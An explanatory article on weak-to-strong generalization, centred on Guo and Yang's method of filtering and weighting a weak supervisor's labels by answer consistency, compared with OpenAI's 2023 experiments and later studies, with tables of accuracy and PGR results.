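# Reliability-aware alignment: filtering and weighting a weak supervisor's labels in weak-to-strong generalization

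## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Reliability-aware alignment trains a strong language model on a weaker model's answers when some of those answers are wrong and it isn't known which. Guo and Yang (2024) proposed it in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They ask the weaker model several variations of each question and measure how well its answers agree. They then train the strong model either on only the questions with the most consistent answers, or on all the answers, giving more weight to the more frequent ones.

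The weaker model stands in for a human who makes mistakes. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, developers fit it to its purpose largely through further training, called fine-tuning. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so some ratings would be wrong, and training would reinforce the answers they favored.

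Remedies for this are hard to test directly because nobody has the correct answers to compare with. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned this weak supervisor on correct labels for a task, then had it answer questions from outside its training data. Its answers, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels, and a larger model, the strong student, was trained on them. The team also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. The accuracy it reached that way is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do under perfect supervision. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Naive training means fine-tuning on all the weak labels as they are.

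The team's measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. In one case from Guo and Yang, Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, supervises the 13-billion-parameter Llama2-13B on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions from 57 subjects. The supervisor answers 0.404 of the test questions correctly, the student 0.500 after training on the filtered labels, and the ceiling is 0.509. The student beats its supervisor by 0.096 out of a possible 0.105, a PGR of about 0.91.

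### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI ran the experiment on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the component that scores answers during training. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Under naive training, the students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered more than 40% for some small gaps between the two models, but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Recovery was lowest in reward modeling, the task closest to actual alignment work, at roughly 10%.

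Preference data has since become more tractable, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training showed no statistically significant improvement.

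Training pushes a student to reproduce its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it is unclear why the student should ever outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues favored the explanation that pretraining has already given the student most of what it needs, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle in round numbers with a student at 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor at 70% and ends at 75%. Its explanation starts from complementary knowledge, the idea that each model gets things right that the other gets wrong. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a quite different explanation, which does not require a superior student. Its supervisor and student are linear regressions of the same kind, and the student trains to convergence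 on a limited number of labeled examples. That number caps how many dimensions the student's solution can occupy, so the student cannot copy the supervisor exactly.

Students still copy some of their supervisor's errors. If a student agreed with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, their rate of agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy. OpenAI found that under naive training the rate was often noticeably higher than that. On reward modeling with large gaps between the models, the student's true accuracy rose early in training, then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the team. In a separate test, errors that were harder to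 imitate did less damage.

### Correcting the student or correcting the labels

OpenAI's most successful remedy on the language datasets, the auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student overrule its labels. On a yes/no task the weak label is a probability, say 0.3 for "yes". Naive training pulls the student's prediction towards 0.3. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, hardened to 0 or 1

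Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold and so is rounded up to 1. If α, the weight on the student's rounded prediction, is 0.75, the highest value OpenAI used for its largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student therefore keeps answering "yes" even though the supervisor's label favors "no". α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so at the beginning the target comes mostly from the supervisor's labels.

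With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a GPT-4 student under a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive training. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tried it on Llama 3 8B, which Guo and Yang also use as a student, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test). A later theoretical analysis by Xu, Yao and colleagues, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), gives the idea some support by suggesting that less spread-out student predictions can promote weak-to-strong generalization.

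Guo and Yang work on the labels instead, using only the supervisor's answers, and not the student's predictions, to decide which labels count. OpenAI had tried something similar by keeping only the labels its supervisor was most confident about, with limited success. The confidence loss sets its threshold so that half of each batch hardens to 1, which is practical only when a task has few possible answers. Counting how often the supervisor repeats an answer also works for numerical answers to mathematics problems, and since it needs no access to the supervisor's parameters, the supervisor could in principle be a person. If a supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time, however, the procedure cannot correct it, even where the student would have answered correctly by itself. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues instead for finding out whether the strong model can already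 answer correctly.

### How the experiment differs from human supervision

OpenAI warned that its setup may be easier than the real problem. One of the two reasons it gave is imitation saliency, which is how easily a student can learn its supervisor's mistakes. A future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so it may easily reproduce a human rater's errors. OpenAI's students had no comparable practice at predicting small language models, so the finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not carry over to human supervisors.

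Pretraining leakage is a concern because the student's pretraining data already contained good human answers to similar questions, in online forums for example. A model could not learn superhuman abilities this way, and those abilities may be harder to draw out. In a small check with image models, OpenAI used AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a classifier built on a newer network pretrained without labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, closing about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling, so a student can outperform its supervisor without leaked answers.

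Pretraining still matters a great deal. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 pretraining snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B and trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. The early snapshots (for Pythia, roughly the first 15) failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, and then the improvement leveled off. Success correlated with how easily a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from the student's internal activations. These experiments don't show whether the later snapshots succeeded because human answers had leaked into the pretraining data or because their representations were generally better, but they give reason to doubt that a student will beat its supervisor on a task that pretraining hasn't prepared it for.

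Human errors may also follow patterns. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that supervisors and unlabeled data often carry systematic biases, such as associations with demographic groups, and analyzes how these biases can make weak-to-strong generalization fail. In their limitations, Guo and Yang list annotator bias and differences in expertise as matters for further research.

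### Guo and Yang's version

Guo and Yang kept OpenAI's design but changed most of the details. They used four datasets. In Hellaswag, a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. MMLU is the exam collection described above. In ETHICS-commonsense, a model judges whether a typical American would approve of what the narrator of a short story did. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

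OpenAI converted all its language datasets into yes/no questions, with the two answers about equally common, and trained its students on the supervisor's probabilities. Guo and Yang's models write their answers as text, and the student is trained to reproduce that text word by word. A single text answer doesn't show how sure the supervisor was, so the supervisor is questioned repeatedly to try to recover that information. The GSM8K prompt requires the number on the first line and the explanation on the second, so the models have to answer before doing any working. This probably explains why even the ceilings on GSM8K are below 13%.

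The models in each of the four pairings are much closer in size than those in most of OpenAI's. Llama2-7B supervises Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and Mistral-7B supervises Llama3-8B. Every fine-tuning run made three passes through the data on four Nvidia 3090 graphics cards and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For Hellaswag, Guo and Yang drew 5,000 questions to train the supervisor, 5,000 for it to label and 5,000 for the test. They split the ETHICS training data into halves of 6,955, one for each model, and halved the GSM8K training data in the same way. For MMLU they kept the official split.

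The table gives the accuracy of the supervisor, the naively trained student and the strong ceiling, in that order.

| Supervisor → student | Hellaswag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.801 / 0.812 / 0.855 | 0.404 / 0.444 / 0.509 | 0.790 / 0.672 / 0.842 | 0.058 / 0.062 / 0.074 |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.801 / 0.842 / 0.902 | 0.404 / 0.509 / 0.594 | 0.790 / 0.734 / 0.898 | 0.058 / 0.059 / 0.126 |
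| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.801 / 0.786 / 0.891 | 0.404 / 0.448 / 0.609 | 0.790 / 0.605 / 0.865 | 0.058 / 0.071 / 0.126 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.894 / 0.866 / 0.891 | 0.579 / 0.588 / 0.609 | 0.894 / 0.669 / 0.865 | 0.116 / 0.092 / 0.126 |

The naive student is less accurate than its supervisor in 7 of the 16 cases, including all four ETHICS cases. OpenAI hardly ever saw this. With Llama2-7B as the supervisor, the largest drop is for Llama3-8B, which scores 0.605 against the supervisor's 0.790. Copying the supervisor cannot explain this drop, because a perfect copy would also score 0.790. The student must be making many mistakes that its supervisor does not, although it reaches 0.865 when trained the same way on correct labels.

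Neither the size of the models nor LoRA seems to be the reason. EleutherAI also trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, on labels from a much smaller supervisor, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where one was possible. However, EleutherAI trained its students on probabilities, used the confidence loss by default, and stopped training early based on a held-out set of weak labels. Any of these differences might matter, but Guo and Yang did not test which do. In their setup, a student trained with their methods can beat the naive baseline and still be worse than the model that taught it.

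### Why accuracy belongs beside PGR

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1. Guo and Yang's values go down to −2.44, often because the denominator is small. Llama3-8B scores 18.5 accuracy points below its Llama2-7B supervisor on ETHICS, which gives a PGR of −2.443. On GSM8K it scores only 2.4 points below its Mistral-7B supervisor but gets nearly the same PGR, −2.432.

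PGR breaks down when the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling. This happens with Mistral-7B on Hellaswag (0.894 for the supervisor against 0.891 for the ceiling) and on ETHICS (0.894 against 0.865). Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid in these cases and leave the cells empty. The naive ETHICS student scored 22.5 points below its supervisor, but its PGR would have been about +7.8 because the formula's numerator and denominator are both negative.

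A narrow gap between floor and ceiling also magnifies noise in PGR. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses its own version of PGR, warns that the values become arbitrarily large when the two are close together. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 corresponds to a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, over a gap of about 0.21. On GSM8K, the gap between Llama2-7B and the Llama2-13B ceiling is 0.016, so the same error in accuracy would produce an error of 0.56 in PGR.

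Those 1.6 points are about 21 of the 1,319 test questions, so each question the student gains or loses moves its PGR by almost 0.05. The naive student's PGR of 0.239 reflects a gain of about five questions, while the sampling error for a model that gets 6% of the questions right is around nine questions. Guo and Yang's tables give no error margins, so for GSM8K in particular the raw accuracies are a safer guide than PGR.

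## Estimating which labels to trust by asking repeatedly

Guo and Yang change each question in ways that should not change its answer, then count how often the supervisor's answer changes. For multiple-choice questions, they list all possible orders of the options, pick N of them and write one prompt for each. If the right answer moves from first to third place, its letter changes from A to C, so the count has to use the option's text rather than its letter. GSM8K problems have no options to shuffle, so GPT-4o rewrites each one N times, with instructions to keep the meaning. GPT-4o is far more capable than the supervisors, but it only rewords the problems and does not answer them.

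The supervisor answers all N versions. Guo and Yang merge identical answers into a list of distinct predictions and compute each prediction's share, and then the entropy of the shares:

share = (number of answers that give this prediction) / N

entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

In their example, the five answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2 for 2% and 0.4 each for 5% and 10%, so the entropy is −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 1.05. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the scale is coarse:

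| Split of five answers | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 1 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.33 |
| All differ | 0.2 each | 1.61 |

Uncertainty filtering keeps the questions whose entropy is no higher than the median, while reliability re-weighting works from the share of each answer.

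The paper doesn't state N, although its example has five answers. N matters because a supervisor that guesses at random will sometimes give the same answer every time by luck. With four options and five versions, this happens in about 0.4% of cases. ETHICS has only two possible answers, "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for some stories and "right" or "wrong" for others. Two options have only two orders, so shuffling yields two versions, and a random guesser gives the same answer to both half the time. With two versions, the entropy can be only 0 or 0.69. Guo and Yang don't say whether they made more versions for this dataset in some other way. Two orders are still enough to expose a supervisor that always picks the first option.

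### How well agreement predicts a correct label

Guo and Yang checked the estimate against the correct labels, which the method itself never uses. They grouped Llama2-7B's weak labels by entropy and computed the accuracy of each group. On all four datasets, accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. They also averaged the reliability scores that re-weighting derives from the shares, and these averages were highest where the supervisor's label was correct. (For Hellaswag and MMLU, the text names Llama2-13B as the supervisor in this second check and the caption names Llama2-7B. The caption is probably right, since the 13B model is only ever a student in the main experiments.)

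This is good evidence that consistent labels are more often correct than inconsistent ones, but the consistent labels can still be mostly wrong. On GSM8K, Llama2-7B answers 5.8% of the test questions correctly. If it does equally well on the questions it labels, and all its correct answers fall in the more consistent half, that half would still be only 11.6% correct. The check also covered only one supervisor, which Guo and Yang had fine-tuned on correct labels from the same dataset. They did not test whether agreement is as informative on questions unlike those the supervisor trained on.

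### Errors that repeat

Shuffling and rewording reveal answers that depend on how the question is presented, but not mistakes that the supervisor makes consistently. A supervisor that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose Sydney in every order, and its entropy will be 0, the same as if it had always chosen Canberra.

Guo and Yang acknowledge that their methods may work less well if the supervisor is consistently wrong. They expect this to matter less with human supervisors, whose labels are unlikely to be "entirely meaningless or incorrect". But even if the labels aren't entirely incorrect, a consistent mistake about one type of question could be enough to teach the student that mistake.

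OpenAI's 2023 experiments show that students' results can vary widely depending on which labels are wrong, even when overall label accuracy is the same. The team took correct labels and flipped some of them until the accuracy matched that of a real weak supervisor. One set had random errors. In others, the errors fell on the longest questions, the shortest, those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's errors.

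A simpler OpenAI test combined random and systematic errors. The team trained linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce its labels perfectly. Students did not improve much on such supervisors. When the team added random errors to one supervisor's labels, the student averaged out those errors but learned the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

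This weakens the case for filtering by consistency. Such filtering most easily removes errors similar to those a student with enough data can average out by itself, and it misses the ones a student is most likely to learn. It would also make consistent errors a larger share of those that remain. Filtering could still help, because answers that change with the order of the options aren't necessarily random and may occur mainly on certain kinds of question. Guo and Yang's students also had only a few thousand questions, which may be too few to average out much error.

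OpenAI also tested an extreme case in which copying the supervisor was trivial, by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR under naive training fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes a statistical model in which both the student's original training data and the weak labels are biased. In that model, training on the weak labels does not lead to the true answer even as the data grow, and mixing in the original data generally doesn't fix this.

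### Reading the supervisor's internal state

A second supervisor can expose an error that the first one repeats, unless both make it. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses several weak models to imitate the variety of human opinion and estimates confidence from their answers. *DC-W2S* (2026) checks both whether several weak supervisors agree on a step of biological reasoning and whether they judge similar steps consistently.

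Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead estimate a label's reliability from the supervisor's activations. Their neural trust function is a small network that takes the last-layer activations at the final token of the supervisor's answer and outputs an estimated probability that the answer is correct. They train it on questions with known answers to predict whether the supervisor's response is right or wrong. They then apply it to the supervisor's responses to new questions without known answers and keep the labels with the highest scores.

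For world knowledge, they trained the network on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice collections. Each selection method supplied the same number of training examples, equal to the number of questions the supervisor had answered correctly, capped at 2,000. They used the correct labels to count these questions but not to choose the examples. The table shows the student's average accuracy, in percent, for two pairs of models. The supervisors' averages were 52.6 for Qwen3-0.6B and 43.1 for OLMo2-1B.

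| How the training examples were chosen | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| At random (their version of naive training) | 83.8 | 74.7 |
| Supervisor's confidence | 83.8 | 75.1 |
| Confidence, with five solved examples in the prompt | 84.8 | 77.9 |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| Separate reward model | 82.6 | 78.4 |
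| Neural trust function | 84.9 | 80.9 |
| Correct labels | 85.2 | 81.2 |

The Qwen result is less impressive than it looks, because training on randomly selected labels already comes within 1.4 points of training on correct ones. Adding five solved examples to the prompt before measuring confidence also does almost as well as the trust function. The OLMo pair is a harder test, because random selection improves on the untrained student by only 0.9 points out of a possible 7.4, while the trust function improves on it by 7.1.

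The trust function also helps when training on weak labels makes the student worse, as it often did in Guo and Yang's experiments. On competition mathematics, with Gemma3-1B supervising Llama3.1-8B, the student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 51.1% after training on the trusted ones, and 51.7% after training on correct labels.

The trust function may help mainly by selecting better examples to train on, rather than by removing wrong labels. In chess, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1% accuracy when trained on puzzles the trust function selected, against 39.9% with the same number of correctly labeled puzzles chosen without it. About 5% of the selected labels differed from the official answer. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those labels with the official answers, accuracy fell slightly to 43.6%, partly because some of the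 "wrong" moves were good ones. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty doesn't explain the advantage for this student.

Unlike Guo and Yang's method, a trust function needs labeled data, though the data need not come from the task where it will be used. In a chess test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the chance that a correct label gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.76 with 100 labeled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A network trained on MMLU averaged 0.92 on the other multiple-choice collections, but the figure was only 0.56 for one trained on chess. Results also varied among the multiple-choice collections. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the figure was 1.00 on OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions, but 0.76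 on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations and is the closest of the five to the judgments that alignment depends on.

A trust function learns from right and wrong answers, so it could in principle flag a mistake that the supervisor repeats every time, if such mistakes look different in the activations. The experiments don't isolate that case. They also don't show that trust functions beat repeated questioning, because they didn't include consistency across variations of a prompt among the methods compared. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do cite Guo and Yang's entropy as an example of a signal taken from a model's outputs, and argue that such signals often reward confident errors.

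### Human annotators

A trust function has to read the supervisor's activations, so it can't be used when the supervisor is a person. Guo and Yang write that their method can be "seamlessly applied to human annotators", but they did not test it on any. A person who sees the same question five times with the options shuffled will probably recognize it and repeat the first answer, so agreement between the answers would partly measure memory. Collecting five answers also costs five times as much as collecting one. Guo and Yang admit that their estimates may not fully handle the subjectivity of human labels.

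*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares different people's answers instead of asking one person repeatedly. Several annotators judge which of two responses is better, or call it a tie. The true preferences and each annotator's reliability are both unknown, so the method estimates them together by alternating between two steps. The first step uses the current reliability estimates to calculate, for every pair of responses, the probability that each verdict is the true one. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator reports "first", "second" or "tie" when each of these is the true verdict. An annotator's reliability score is their rate of correct reports, averaged over the three verdicts.

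The method then drops the pairs it judges to be ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. For each remaining pair, it ignores individual tie votes, computes the entropy of the other votes, weighting each vote by its annotator's reliability, and converts the result into a weight on the training loss. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, a three-to-two split among five equally reliable annotators gives a weight of about 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

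Huang and colleagues tested this on two collections of human judgments about helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, with an average reliability of 0.646. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons, which the paper attributes to six unidentified annotators. The team therefore treated each position in the annotation list as one person, which may make the estimates less accurate. On both collections, the share of pairs classed as ties rose from about 12% under a simple average to about 30%.

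They added the method to three ways of training on preferences and tested each on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Of the 36 win rates they compared, 32 rose, 15 by a statistically significant amount, and four fell slightly. In a typical case, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The table gives the model's win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, with the rates on the first adjusted for response length.

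| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Without the pairs annotators felt least confident about | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Weighting by agreement, without estimating reliability | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Full method | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Weighting labels by agreement had almost no effect until the team also estimated which annotators were reliable. This suggests that counting votes may not be enough with human annotators. It doesn't refute Guo and Yang, who measure one supervisor's agreement with itself.

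This method scores annotators by how much they agree with one another, so if most of them share a mistake, it raises their scores and lowers those of the dissenters who are right. Annotators whose values differ from the majority's can also look unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but the model still trains on only one preferred response for each pair.

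## Discarding the questions the supervisor is unsure about

With uncertainty filtering, Guo and Yang keep a question only if its entropy is no higher than the dataset's median. All N versions of a kept question enter the training set, each paired with the supervisor's answer to it.

Guo and Yang describe this rule as keeping the most certain half of the data, but it can keep much more, because entropy takes so few values that many questions tie. Suppose the supervisor answers five versions of each question, and all five answers agree on 60% of the questions. The median entropy is then 0, and the filter keeps all 60%. If the answers all agree on 45% of the questions and split four to one on another 20%, the median is 0.50 and the filter keeps 65%. With only two versions per question, if the two answers differed on more than half the questions, the median would be the maximum entropy and the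 filter would remove nothing.

The training data also includes minority answers to the kept questions. If the five answers to a question split four to one, the student trains on all of them, so at least one of the five labels is wrong.

### Results on the four datasets

Filtering can enlarge the training set even as it removes questions, because each kept question appears several times. With five versions of each question and half the questions kept, the student would train on 2.5 times as many examples as a naive student. For a fairer comparison, Guo and Yang also trained students on a random sample of the filtered examples, equal in number to the original questions. The table gives, in order, accuracy after naive training, after filtering with this size-matched sample, and after filtering with all the examples.

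| Supervisor → student | Hellaswag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 0.812 / 0.800 / 0.827 | 0.444 / 0.446 / 0.500 | 0.672 / 0.813 / 0.765 | 0.062 / 0.065 / 0.062 |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 0.842 / 0.848 / 0.861 | 0.509 / 0.509 / 0.458 | 0.734 / 0.816 / 0.820 | 0.059 / 0.072 / 0.071 |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.786 / 0.841 / 0.861 | 0.448 / 0.471 / 0.476 | 0.605 / 0.804 / 0.809 | 0.071 / 0.074 / 0.074 |
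| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 0.866 / 0.874 / 0.900 | 0.588 / 0.594 / 0.603 | 0.669 / 0.829 / 0.859 | 0.092 / 0.096 / 0.105 |

When trained on all the examples, the filtered student beats the naive one in 14 of the 16 cases and ties in one. Its one loss is on MMLU when Llama2-7B supervises Mistral-7B, by 0.458 to 0.509. It beats its own supervisor in 13 cases, compared with 9 for naive training. The size-matched student also beats the naive one in 14 cases, with one tie and one loss, so a larger training set can't be the whole reason filtering helps. The extra examples also seem to help, since the full set does better than the sample in 11 cases and worse in 4.

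The gains vary widely across datasets. Averaged over the four pairs of models, filtering with all the examples adds 14.3 percentage points on ETHICS, 3.6 on Hellaswag, 1.2 on MMLU and 0.7 on GSM8K. On ETHICS, naive training had left every student well below its supervisor, and most of the gain only closes that gap. For example, with Llama2-7B as the supervisor, Llama3-8B rises from 0.605 to 0.809, only 0.019 above the supervisor.

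The one loss, on MMLU, is puzzling. The size-matched sample came from the same filtered questions and scored 0.509, level with naive training, so the choice of questions alone doesn't explain the drop to 0.458. Either the additional examples lowered accuracy or accuracy varies by several points between training runs, and we can't tell which because the results are reported without error margins.

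### Missing controls

Filtering gives the student fewer questions, in varied forms, with labels that are more often right. To isolate the effect of better labels, Guo and Yang would have needed to train a student on all versions of all the questions, with no filter, but they don't report doing so. Shuffling the options might itself help, by teaching the student that an option's position carries no information, and the size-matched sample also has shuffled options. In a related 2023 experiment, OpenAI had strong students rephrase their inputs and penalized them for answering the two versions differently. It found no improvement on a selection of language datasets, but this is only indirect evidence about Guo and Yang's setup.

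Guo and Yang also don't compare their method with majority voting. The simplest way to use the supervisor's five answers to a question is to label the question with the most common one. This would keep every question and remove the minority answers that uncertainty filtering leaves in. They don't compare their method with OpenAI's confidence loss either, which they could have adapted to the three datasets that have a fixed set of answers.

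Their results are therefore fairly good evidence that the whole procedure beats naive training in their setup, but much weaker evidence that selecting reliable labels causes the improvement.

### Why OpenAI's filter helped less

OpenAI had already tried filtering, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisor's confidence predicted its accuracy well, but filtering helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy on yes/no questions. The benefit disappeared once labels were 70% to 80% accurate. The team saw the same pattern in chess, though it did not tune the method carefully.

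Guo and Yang's filter helped on Hellaswag and ETHICS, where the supervisors answer between 79% and 89% of the test questions correctly. Three differences might explain this, although neither team ran experiments to separate their effects. One is the share of questions kept. A filter that discards at least 80% of the data has to improve the labels a great deal to make up for the lost data.

The form of the labels may matter more. OpenAI's students trained on probabilities, so a label of 0.55 for "yes" already indicated that the supervisor was almost undecided, and removing it changed little. Guo and Yang's text labels don't include this information, so filtering them can help more. Their naive students also performed unusually poorly, especially on ETHICS, which left more room for improvement.

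Later experiments on confidence filtering fit OpenAI's pattern fairly well. On the general-knowledge questions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, selecting by confidence barely beat random selection. In chess, where their Qwen3-0.6B supervisor solved 6.9% of the puzzles, filtering raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 27.0% to 36.9% but didn't help the 14-billion-parameter student, which went from 38.1% to 37.5%.

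OpenAI's trial and two papers approached weak-to-strong generalization through the reliability of weak labels before Guo and Yang, who write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to do so. One of the papers, Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), appeared four months before Guo and Yang's, which cites it. Liu and Alahi had several specialized image classifiers supervise one student, used the student's latest predictions to choose a supervisor for each image, and rejected labels when the models involved disagreed. The other, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, estimates confidence scores for weak labels and came out earlier in the same month as Guo and Yang's paper. Guo and Yang's new contribution seems to be estimating reliability from one supervisor's consistency across reworded or reordered versions of a question.

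### Filtering and then relabeling

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of filtering by consistency. The researchers worked on mathematics and let the models reason step by step before answering. In their main experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised the much larger Llama 3 70B. They used the supervisor, a chat model, off the shelf, without fine-tuning it on correct labels for the task.

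In the first stage, the supervisor answers each question ten times. The question's wording stays the same, but the answers can vary because the model generates text with some randomness. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten answers is the confidence score. Shi and colleagues keep the questions whose scores reach a chosen threshold and fine-tune the student on them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned student, now better than its supervisor, answers each discarded question several times. Shi and colleagues use its consistent answers as labels, add these newly labeled questions to the first set, and train the original 70B model again on the combined data.

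On GSM8K, the supervisor scored 74.8% and the naive student 75.20%. The first stage raised the student to 80.28% and the second to 81.50%, compared with a ceiling of 80.36%. These are the best results among several thresholds, and the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the student roughly matched the ceiling. When the models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, the supervisor scored only 14.6% and the naive student 13.64%, which supports the suspicion that Guo and Yang's answer-first prompt limited their GSM8K results.

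The next table shows how accuracy (in percent) changed with the threshold in the first stage. The second pair of models is DeepSeek 7B Chat supervising DeepSeek 67B. MATH is a collection of competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Training labels | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| At least 30% agreement | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
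| At least 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| At least 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| At least 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Correct labels (ceiling) | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

(The paper's text puts the naive Llama 3 student at 18.2% on MATH, but its detailed results give 27.2%, and only that figure fits the reported PGR of 36%.)

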